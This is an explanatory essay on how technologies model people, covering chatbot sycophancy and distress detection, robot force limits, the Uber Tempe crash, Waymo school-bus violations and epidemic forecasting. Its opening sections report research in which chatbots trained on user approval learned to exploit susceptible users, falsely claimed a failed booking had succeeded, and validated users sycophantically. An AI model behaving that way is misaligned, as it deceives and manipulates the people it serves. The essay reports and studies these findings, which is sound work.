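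Standard benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse on them than before. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed. When Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

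All of the users were simulated, and the researchers told the simulator to make some of them reward bad replies, so the experiments can't show how many real people would. The booking tool also failed every time, a fault that a company would soon fix. But the argument requires only that a small share of real users reward bad replies, and ratings from real users make that plausible.

### Approval by real users

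*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's voters had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but on average the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. These are stated intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor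 conflict, so they may not predict whether anyone actually apologised. But a company that trains its models on such quality ratings would still be rewarding sycophantic replies.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or take over personal decisions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% showed severe potential for distorting beliefs, usually because Claude validated what the user already thought and rarely because it invented something outright.

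In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values got a lower share than average, often because the users regretted doing so.

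In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later would help when someone regrets sending a message, but it would help much less when someone has come to believe in a conspiracy and is still grateful to the chatbot for uncovering it.

Training on preferences need not make replies more harmful. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies. For each prompt, they used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among up to 32 replies from Claude. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but a reward model meant to prevent harm should have lowered the share.

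### Estimating who is in distress

To foresee this kind of harm, a company has to recognise a state of mind that users may not mention and that their ratings don't show. Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI deployed a further update on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

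OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company estimates distress. OpenAI first writes a detailed guide to the signs of a problem and to good and bad replies, and has outside clinicians review it. It then searches real conversations for those signs and tests models on difficult examples. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote model answers, rated replies or gave advice. The last column of the table shows the results when clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on conversations chosen because they were hard.

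| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

These small percentages represent many people. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people are counted in more than one row.

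OpenAI warns that these are early estimates and that small changes in method can alter them greatly. In a hypothetical example, if 1,500 of a million users were planning suicide, a detector might find 90% of them (1,350 people) and wrongly flag 0.5% of everyone else (4,993 people). Only 21% of those flagged would be at risk, and counting the flags would give a rate of 0.63%, about four times the true rate. OpenAI's post explains this trade-off between missing people and flagging the wrong ones, but gives no figure for either error. In another post, OpenAI conceded that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious content was and let through material it should have blocked.

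The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's reply was desirable. Their agreement is little evidence of how often the software correctly recognises a suicidal user, because a model could give excellent replies to every suicidal user it recognises while missing half of those in danger.

OpenAI's automated tests show much larger gains than its clinicians found. On hard conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. The automated tests and the clinicians' review used different older models and different conversations, so their results need not match. But OpenAI uses the same guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the clinicians' smaller figures are stronger evidence.

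Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one Claude conversation in 300. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because they counted conversations instead of people and included abuse, illness and financial collapse as well as suicidal thoughts. When they checked their classifier against human labels, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". That test is lenient, since it accepts a rating of "moderate" where a human chose "severe". A quick first filter also discarded a little over 10% of the conversations that should have gone on to full rating.

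In both cases the company that sells the chatbot also produced the estimates. OpenAI describes some of its clinical graders as independent, but they belong to a network that it built. Outside researchers already test chatbots' replies with invented patients. To check how many distressed users a detector misses, they would need access to real conversations and a separate way to find out whether those users were distressed.

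### Protection and exploitation

A reliable detector of vulnerable people could also help someone exploit them. If software gives a conversation a distress score of 0.9, a company can send the user to a more careful model and show a crisis line number. The company can also use the score to offer an expensive subscription when the person is least able to refuse. Garrabrant's worry about models of people applies here, because an overseer who finds the score inside the system doesn't know which way it is being used.

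The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest, however, that withholding the detector would endanger people more than it would protect them. A chatbot trained on user approval learns to exploit susceptible users when they reward harmful replies. It doesn't need a concept of vulnerability to do this, because it can pick these users out by a cue as incidental as a favourite colour. It doesn't learn to protect them from the same ratings, since those ratings reward the harm. Somebody has to decide what distress looks like and what a good reply would be, which is why OpenAI needed clinicians.

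A chatbot may even learn harmful behavior more slowly when a user is explicitly described as vulnerable. Williams and colleagues suggest that their chatbot learned more slowly from profiles that mentioned gullibility because its safety training made it more careful with gullible people, though it still learned eventually. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the finding that the chatbot learned faster from a meaningless cue.

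An advertiser, a thief or a later owner of the company could deliberately exploit distressed users far more easily with a list of them than with a chatbot that had drifted into targeting them. This is a good reason to restrict how the score is used. A company can use it to trigger crisis help but not for advertising or sales, and can leave users' approval in flagged conversations out of the training rewards. Outsiders can audit such rules more easily than they can search a network for an implicit model. The rules would only partly prevent accidental targeting, though, because in the experiments a chatbot could learn harmful behaviour even from borderline conversations that a filter had let through.

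### Privacy

To detect distress, software has to examine private conversations for signs of mental illness. People may confide in a chatbot because they don't want a doctor, an employer or a relative to know. If they learn that it is assessing them, some will say less, including some who most need help. A false alarm also attaches a sensitive label to a healthy person, which would happen to 79% of those flagged in the invented example above.

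Anthropic studies conversations without having people read them. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, in which language models rate each conversation, group similar ones and write summaries with paraphrased quotations. They say nobody viewed user data without permission. Privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, and they couldn't find out what happened to the users afterwards.

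Clio is a fairly good answer to the objection when a company wants to know how common a problem is, but it doesn't help the company direct a particular person to a crisis line. Signs of risk may also emerge only over weeks, in remarks that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI has therefore developed "safety summaries", which carry relevant context from one conversation to later ones. In response to concerns about scope, OpenAI says that this work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and that everyday replies stayed much the same in internal tests. It also says that it may extend similar methods to biology and cyber security. A company that keeps such notes across conversations has a psychological model of an individual, and the user's ability to see, correct or delete that model matters as much as its accuracy.

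## Industrial robots and self-driving cars near people

A factory can use a table of forces and one formula to keep a robot arm from injuring the worker beside it. It doesn't need to estimate the worker's state of mind, as a chatbot company must do to protect a user in distress. Self-driving cars are a harder case than robot arms because they have to predict where people will go.

### Limits on force and speed

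Most industrial robots work behind fences because an arm swinging a car door at full speed could kill someone. Others share a bench with people. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that describes four ways for robots and people to work together safely. The robot can stop whenever someone enters its area. A worker can lead it by hand. It can slow down and stop as people approach, so that it never touches them. It can also be allowed to touch them, provided the contact is gentle enough. Only this last method, called power and force limiting, needs a model of what a collision does to a body.

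*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, includes the specification's contact limits unchanged as Annex M. The revision also moved away from the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only an application can count as collaborative, because a light, rounded arm is no longer harmless once someone fits it with a blade. The companion standard, ISO 10218-1, covers the robot itself. Its 2025 changes include a test of the maximum force that certain robots can exert (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*).

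The formula for the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(k × μ)

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the body part at the moment of impact, in metres per second. F is the force limit for that part of the body, in newtons. The stiffness k is the force needed to press the flesh in by one metre, if it kept resisting at the same rate. The effective mass μ combines the robot and the person:

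1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

m_R is the share of the robot's mass that takes part in the blow, which the specification estimates as half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot is carrying. m_H is the corresponding mass for the body part.

The formula models flesh as a spring. When the arm hits someone, it compresses the spring until the arm and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then, the spring has absorbed ½μv² of kinetic energy. A spring compressed to a force F stores F²/(2k) of energy. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the permitted speed.

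For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg. Suppose the arm has 23.9 kg of moving parts and carries nothing, as in an example from *Safe physical HRI* (2019). Then m_R is 11.95 kg and μ is 9.2 kg. The limit of 140 newtons applies to a slow, sustained push. For an impact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, so

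v = 280 / √(25,000 × 9.2) = 0.58 m/s

This is less than half of walking pace, and at that speed the arm would press the chest in by about 11 millimetres.

*Safe physical HRI* itself gives a permitted speed of 0.50 m/s, because it uses the specification's separate limit on pressure. If the arm touches the chest with one square centimetre of its surface, it reaches the pressure limit at 240 newtons. Designers can raise the permitted speed by making the contact surface broader, until the force limit becomes the stricter of the two.

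The permitted speed falls when the person can't recoil. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculated permitted speeds of 0.13 and 0.16 m/s for two arms that might trap a hand against a table. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's formula doesn't cover trapping. The specification only sets a lower maximum force for slow contact.

The calculation leaves out the worker's beliefs and intentions, so the limit is 0.58 m/s whether the worker trusts the arm, fears it or is asleep. The formula does contain some assumptions about behaviour. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification gives a thigh a mass of 75 kg, although a typical thigh weighs about 10 kg, because a standing person can't swing the leg away from a blow. Someone sitting on a stool might be able to. The formula also limits the relative speed of the arm and the worker, but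 the robot controls only its own speed. If a worker walks into a stationary arm at 1.4 m/s, the impact exceeds the limit. *3D Collision-Force-Map* deals with this by assuming that the worker's hand isn't moving.

A robot that could recognise which part of the body was in its way could move faster near a chest than near a face. Zanella and colleagues say that most factories instead assume the worst case and accept a slower robot, partly because the recognition technology isn't reliable enough and partly because small firms prefer something simpler.

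### Pain thresholds

At least some of the force limits are based on when volunteers said they began to feel pain, rather than on properties of their tissue. According to Zanella and colleagues, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. The other source for the limits was a set of German recommendations on forces that carry a low risk of minor injury. The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* says that the Mainz researchers did the study for the ISO committee.

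Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) give a different history in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*. They say that the limits are based on a literature survey and that nobody had ever verified them in experiments with people. The two accounts would be compatible if Behrens and Zimmermann meant only the limits taken from the German recommendations, but their wording covers all of them. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), which helped pay for their research, also says in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that it wants ISO 10218-2 to contain verified limits. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision kept the old numbers.

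Newer measurements can give a much lower limit. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IFF struck more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum or pressed a probe against them. Their force limit for an impact on the breastbone is 110 newtons, compared with the 280 newtons the specification allows for the chest. Behrens and Zimmermann also measured the breastbone's stiffness, at 25.6 newtons per millimetre once the soft outer layer has given way. With these two values, the arm in the example has to slow from 0.58 to about 0.23 m/s. The researchers considered it too dangerous to strike anyone on the neck muscle, so they estimated its values from those of the jaw muscle.

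Even under the new limits, a collision may still hurt. Behrens and Zimmermann base the limits on the 75th percentile of the forces in the experiments. If each of those forces is the one at which a volunteer first felt pain, then three in four volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The table of limits is therefore an aggregate model as well as a physical one, and it can be wrong about the particular person next to the robot.

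Engineers base limits on pain because they can't injure volunteers to find out where injury begins. Zanella and colleagues explain that existing injury thresholds come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises and other mild harm. Pain usually starts before injury does, so a limit on pain should also prevent injury. But reports of pain vary more from person to person than the force needed to break a bone. Pain also doesn't depend on energy in a simple way. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain. In one of the Fraunhofer studies, blocks of different sizes produced very different forces but pressed about equally far into the flesh. Behrens and Zimmermann infer that the depth of the dent determines whether contact hurts.

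The limits are a physical model in the sense used here, which includes sensory response, and the European Union's AI Act also treats pain as a physical state and not an emotion. But this physical model depends on what people say about their minds. A volunteer who says "now it hurts" is describing an experience, and the answer may depend on whether the volunteer is nervous or wants to seem tough.

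More important for manipulation, the researchers collected these reports once and turned them into constants. The robot doesn't estimate what anybody is feeling. A malicious programmer can use its table to find out how hard the arm must hit to cause pain, but not to change a worker's mind.

### The crash in Tempe

A car cannot make contact harmless in this way and still travel at a useful speed. For a 2,000 kg car, the formula for the chest would give a speed limit of 0.28 m/s, or about one kilometre an hour. Cars therefore have to avoid hitting people altogether, which requires predicting where they will be.

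On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car running self-driving software developed by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software recorded. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was 350 feet (107 metres) away when it first detected her.

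| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the left lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
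| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software based its predictions on an object's label and its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. The label usually came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

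The label kept changing, and each time the software discarded the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object. Without her earlier positions, it could not detect that she was moving across the road.

Uber's software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design didn't allow for jaywalking. It could still use their speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never labelled the woman as one.

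The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a full second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms and expected the human operator in the driver's seat to step in. The software did not warn her when the delay began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

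These rules made the crash worse, but the late prediction contributed more to its severity. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from that limit suggests the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour even if it had begun braking immediately.

### A goal, a frequency or a path

Any of three kinds of human model could have filled this gap. One is a physical model of the woman's path. The software observed her for 4.4 seconds between first detecting her and the emergency. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about six metres in that time, which is plenty to establish a speed and direction. Extending her path would have put her in front of the car.

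A Volvo simulation shows how well this can work. Uber had switched off the car's standard emergency braking system because its radar might interfere with the radar on Uber's own system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, all in a straight line at constant speed. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

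A behaviour model could have helped too. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block. Suppose the records contained 150 unidentified objects moving away from the median on that stretch, and 100 of them were people crossing. The software should then have given this object a two in three chance of being a person crossing. That probability wouldn't have been enough to predict where the woman would be in three seconds, but it would have been a good reason to slow down early.

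A psychological model could have included a goal: whatever was in the road might be trying to reach the other side. The software could then have kept considering this possibility each time it changed the object's label. The goal would have had to apply to bicycles and unknown objects as well as pedestrians, because the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber added that goal for pedestrians and also made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Because the updated software also recognised her correctly, the simulation doesn't show which change led it to brake in time.

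The path was the best basis for prediction in this crash, since the car had already measured it and the software threw the measurements away. The goal also involved very little psychology, because Uber's software looked it up from an object's label and lane. A programmer could have filled the same entry with a frequency from old recordings.

A richer psychological model might even have made a worse prediction. If it assumed that the woman had seen the headlights and wanted to stay alive, it would have predicted that she would wait. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment.

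Uber needed a better psychological model of the operator. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber's safety plan depended on her attention, although research has consistently found that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it seldom reviewed the video from inside its cars. After the crash, it brought back the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera is used to estimate attention, a mental state, from the physical direction of the driver's eyes.

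### Predicting where pedestrians will go

The simplest way to predict a pedestrian is to assume constant velocity:

future position = current position + velocity × time

This works well for a second or two when someone is already walking, as in Volvo's simulation, but it fails for someone standing at the kerb. Their velocity is zero, so the formula predicts that they will stay there.

Learned methods are trained on recordings of many pedestrians. A typical network takes in a person's positions over the last few seconds, often with a map and the movements of people nearby, and outputs several possible paths with a probability for each. It can learn that people who stop at a certain kind of kerb usually look for a gap and then walk straight across. Rudenko and colleagues call this the pattern-based approach in their survey.

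Other methods estimate intention. They use cues such as the direction of the man's head, his posture or the state of the traffic light to judge whether he is about to cross. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he has noticed the car. If he has, he steps out 5% of the time, and if he hasn't, 50% of the time. His total chance of stepping out is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 18.5%

Now he looks down at his phone, and the chance that he has noticed the car falls to 20%. The same calculation now puts the risk at 41%, more than double the earlier figure. The increase comes from the estimate of what he believes, and a model of his path wouldn't show it because he hasn't moved.

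Estimating what someone has noticed can give a car an earlier warning. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 metres in one second, roughly the distance it needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Braking one second earlier can therefore allow the car to stop instead of colliding at nearly full speed. But the estimate must be accurate. Modelling preferences did not reliably make the predictions of Swamy and colleagues' simulated car more accurate.

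The improvement is also easy to mismeasure. Researchers commonly score a predictor by the average distance between where it predicted people would be and where they went. If 1,000 people are standing at a kerb and 50 of them walk four metres into the road during the next three seconds, a predictor that predicts everyone will stay put has an average error of only 0.2 metres. A predictor that predicts all 50 crossings but misplaces every person by 0.3 metres would get a worse score, even though a car using it would be safer for pedestrians.

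A car that can predict how pedestrians will react to it also has some influence over them. They may take its slowing down as an invitation to cross, or step back if it creeps forward. Software that models these reactions and is rewarded for short journeys could learn to creep toward every crossing. This would be closer to intimidation than to manipulation, since the pedestrian can see what the car is doing.

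A constant-velocity model can't learn that trick, because its prediction is the same whatever the car does. This seems to support the distinction suggested earlier between human models that take the system's own messages as input and those that don't. But if a car's movements count as messages, ruling out the first kind of model would also prevent the car from predicting that someone will start to cross when it slows down, or that a driver in the next lane will make room for it. To avoid hitting people in traffic, a system needs some of the knowledge that would also let it manipulate them.

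### School buses and hidden children

Self-driving cars still have trouble around children even when the correct action doesn't depend on predicting what anyone will do. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is stopped with its lights activated. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a software recall in December but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it believed recent software fixes were enough. Texas officials had by then counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

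On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car again passed a stopped school bus in Austin, this time one with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The NTSB says that a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then started moving again and passed the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Talk1370, a local radio station, reports another case on March 25, more than three months after Waymo announced the recall, in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

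Better prediction of pedestrians would not solve this problem, because the child at greatest risk may be behind the bus, where the car's sensors can't detect where the child is, is heading or is looking. The law avoids this difficulty by making every driver stop, whether or not a child is in view. It relies on a simple behaviour model, that children getting on or off a bus may run into the road without looking. Legislators applied that model in advance, much as engineers turned reports of pain into a table of forces, so the car only has to recognise the lights and the stop arms.

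Recognition is evidently still unreliable, and the remote worker's answer shows that adding a person doesn't always fix it. A cautious rule would keep the car stopped whenever the remote worker's answer about a school bus conflicts with the car's sensor data. This would sometimes delay other drivers needlessly for a minute or so, but a car that leaves when it should have waited could kill a child.

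Low speed is the other protection for a child whom the sensors haven't detected. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the day the NTSB announced its investigation in Austin. A commentator quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 15 miles per hour it has 36% of the energy it has at 25.

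Slowing a car down, like limiting a robot's force, reduces the harm when prediction fails. A car can't drive at 15 miles per hour everywhere, so it has to slow down where hidden children are most likely. This requires an estimate of how many children use a street at a given hour, which can largely be worked out from a school's timetable and the number of pupils.

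## Forecasts of epidemics and electricity demand

A self-driving car can use a school's timetable to estimate how many children will be on a street, without predicting what any one child will do. Hospitals use similar estimates, on a much larger scale, to plan for the number of beds an epidemic will fill, and grid operators use them to plan for the electricity a country will use the next day. These aggregate models can be accurate without representing anybody's beliefs. They tend to go wrong when many people change their behaviour at once, including in response to the forecast itself.

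### The susceptible–infected–recovered model

The simplest standard model of an epidemic divides a population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who have it and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered and are immune (R). As *Human behavior in the time of COVID-19* explains, such "compartmental" models describe the flow from one group to the next as a rate of change:

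dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

N is the total population, and β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible. S/N is the share of the population that is still susceptible. γ is the fraction of infected people who recover each day. At the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, each infected person infects β/γ others before recovering. Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number, R₀.

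Suppose β is 0.2 and γ is 0.1. People then stay infectious for ten days on average, and each early case infects two others. Infections grow until only half the population is still susceptible. After that, each case infects fewer than one other person, but 15% of the population has the disease at that moment and goes on spreading it. The share z of people who eventually catch it satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

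With R₀ = 2, about 80% of people catch the disease (z = 0.80). In a city of a million where 2% of infected people need a hospital bed, patients fill about 3,100 beds at the peak, and the city can plan for that without knowing who will fall ill.

*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) defines β as the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact transmits the disease. Equations with a constant β therefore assume that people keep commuting and holding weddings while 15% of their city is ill.

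Suppose instead that contacts fall as infections rise:

β = 0.2 / (1 + 50 × I/N)

When 2% of people have the disease, the denominator is 2, so people have half as many contacts as usual. The disease is as contagious as in the original model, but the epidemic now peaks with 1.6% of the population infected, which fills about 320 beds, and 52% of people eventually catch the disease. The epidemic also lasts much longer. Infections halve only about every 170 days after the peak, because people start seeing each other again as the danger recedes. In the original model, they halve about every 12 days toward the end.

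### COVID-19 models with and without a behavioural response

Pant and colleagues fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. In one model, transmission was constant. In the other three, it fell as deaths rose, according to a different formula in each. All three fitted the data better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

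The constant model underestimated how contagious the disease was but overestimated how many people would eventually catch it. Its value of R₀ was typically 1.26 lower than in the main behavioural model, while the share of people eventually infected was about three percentage points higher. Both errors arise because the model uses a single transmission rate for the whole epidemic. The fitted rate is below the true initial rate, and deaths can stop rising in the model only because the virus is running out of people to infect. Pant and colleagues found the same two errors when they fitted the constant model to artificial data for which they knew the right answer. An official who relied on the model could react too weakly at first and later overestimate how many people were immune.

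Fitting past deaths is easier than forecasting future ones. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, recall that some early models predicted millions of American deaths within months, while others expected the pandemic to end by May 2020. Forecasts soon improved. According to an early version of *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, forecasts released in July 2020 had a median error of 1.8% one week ahead and 24.6% twelve weeks ahead. Imperial College London's model had an error of 98.8% at twelve weeks. According to a later version of the paper, transmission models tended to overestimate deaths, probably because people and governments react to worsening conditions, which keeps exponential growth from lasting long.

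Rahmandad and colleagues compared 490,210 forecasts that 61 models made of US deaths. Models that only extrapolated curves or learned patterns from data did relatively well for the first few weeks. Beyond four or five weeks, models of transmission did better on average. Some of the more accurate ones also used data on policies and movement to estimate how transmission would change. The researchers then built a very simple transmission model in which a rising risk of death reduces transmission and a falling risk lets it recover. Its forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead were about as accurate as those of the best existing models. But the researchers designed it after the period it forecast, so they had hindsight that the original forecasters lacked.

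Few of the original forecasters had modelled how governments would respond. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* found only one model of deaths that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse. Rahmandad and colleagues describe an epidemic model that also modelled government behaviour. Its "most likely" scenario assumed that governments would impose restrictions when projected deaths passed eight per million people per day.

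Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, tested three ways of including the public's response in forecasts of deaths for nine regions, most of them large cities. They repeatedly fitted each model to the deaths so far and forecast the next four weeks. They scored each forecast by how wide a range it gave and how far the true figure fell outside that range. The table divides these scores by those of a baseline that predicts no change in weekly deaths, so a figure below 1 is better than the baseline.

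| How the model represents behaviour | Median score relative to baseline | Forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths move people into a cautious group with a lower risk of infection | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Google's records of visits to shops, workplaces and other places set the number of contacts | 0.67 | 60% |
| Reported deaths directly reduce transmission | 0.83 | 58% |

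The model with the cautious group did slightly better than the one with real movement data, although the ranking varied between cities. All three models were more accurate than two simpler ones that only fitted growth curves. The comparison covers only the first wave and uses corrected death counts that forecasters did not have at the time.

Gozzi and colleagues use an aggregate behaviour model, although their name for its cautious group, "risk averse", sounds psychological. The model contains only the rates at which people enter and leave this group, and how much less often they become infected while in it. It does not distinguish people who stay at home out of fear from people whose employer has closed, so nobody could use it to work out which message would frighten a particular person.

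### Mobility data, surveys and simulated people

Records of movement can greatly improve a forecast. *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* gives the example of Los Angeles in mid-April 2020. A forecast without mobility data projected 30,716 cases, and the same forecast with the data projected 12,650. The true number was 10,496. The paper reports that forecasts without mobility data did substantially worse in general.

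Movement is only a rough guide to infection. Gozzi and colleagues assumed that a 40% drop in movement would cut contacts to 36% of their earlier level (0.6 × 0.6), because both people have to be there to meet. In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, movement fell early in 2020 while cases and deaths kept rising, so the model wrongly showed that the epidemic had started to shrink. Forecasters also have no records of next week's movement, so Gozzi and colleagues assumed that it would stay at its latest level.

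Contact surveys, in which people list everyone they met on a given day, are more direct, but they too record behaviour only after the fact. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) avoids both kinds of data by inferring the public's response from reported cases. This is difficult because many combinations of contagiousness and public caution produce similar case counts. In simulations, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) could not estimate the behavioural response correctly from a first wave alone, even with complete and accurate disease data (*Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*). The delay before people react can be about as long as the wave.

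Some researchers now use language models to simulate how people will react. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with pre-pandemic diaries in which people in France had listed their contacts. For each week of the epidemic, the researchers gave a language model the current restrictions and infection figures and had it judge which of these contacts each person would keep. They added up the remaining contacts by age group and used the totals in a model of transmission. They then included the resulting infections in the information they gave the language model for the following week.

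Before the pandemic, people had an average of 12.67 contacts a day. Mao and colleagues used three commercial language models to estimate the figure for the first lockdown. The estimates ranged from 3.15 to 3.74, close to the 3.44 that other researchers had estimated from mobility data. Mao and colleagues also forecast hospital admissions over four weeks from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. Their method's average score was 1,298, where lower is better, compared with 2,443 for forecasts based on mobility data and at least 3,047 for purely statistical methods. For the first week alone, their method was no better than the best statistical method.

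The method was least accurate just before France's second lockdown, because each forecast assumed that existing restrictions would continue. When the government tightened them, the simulated people had 50% more contacts by the fourth week than in a simulation that included the new rules.

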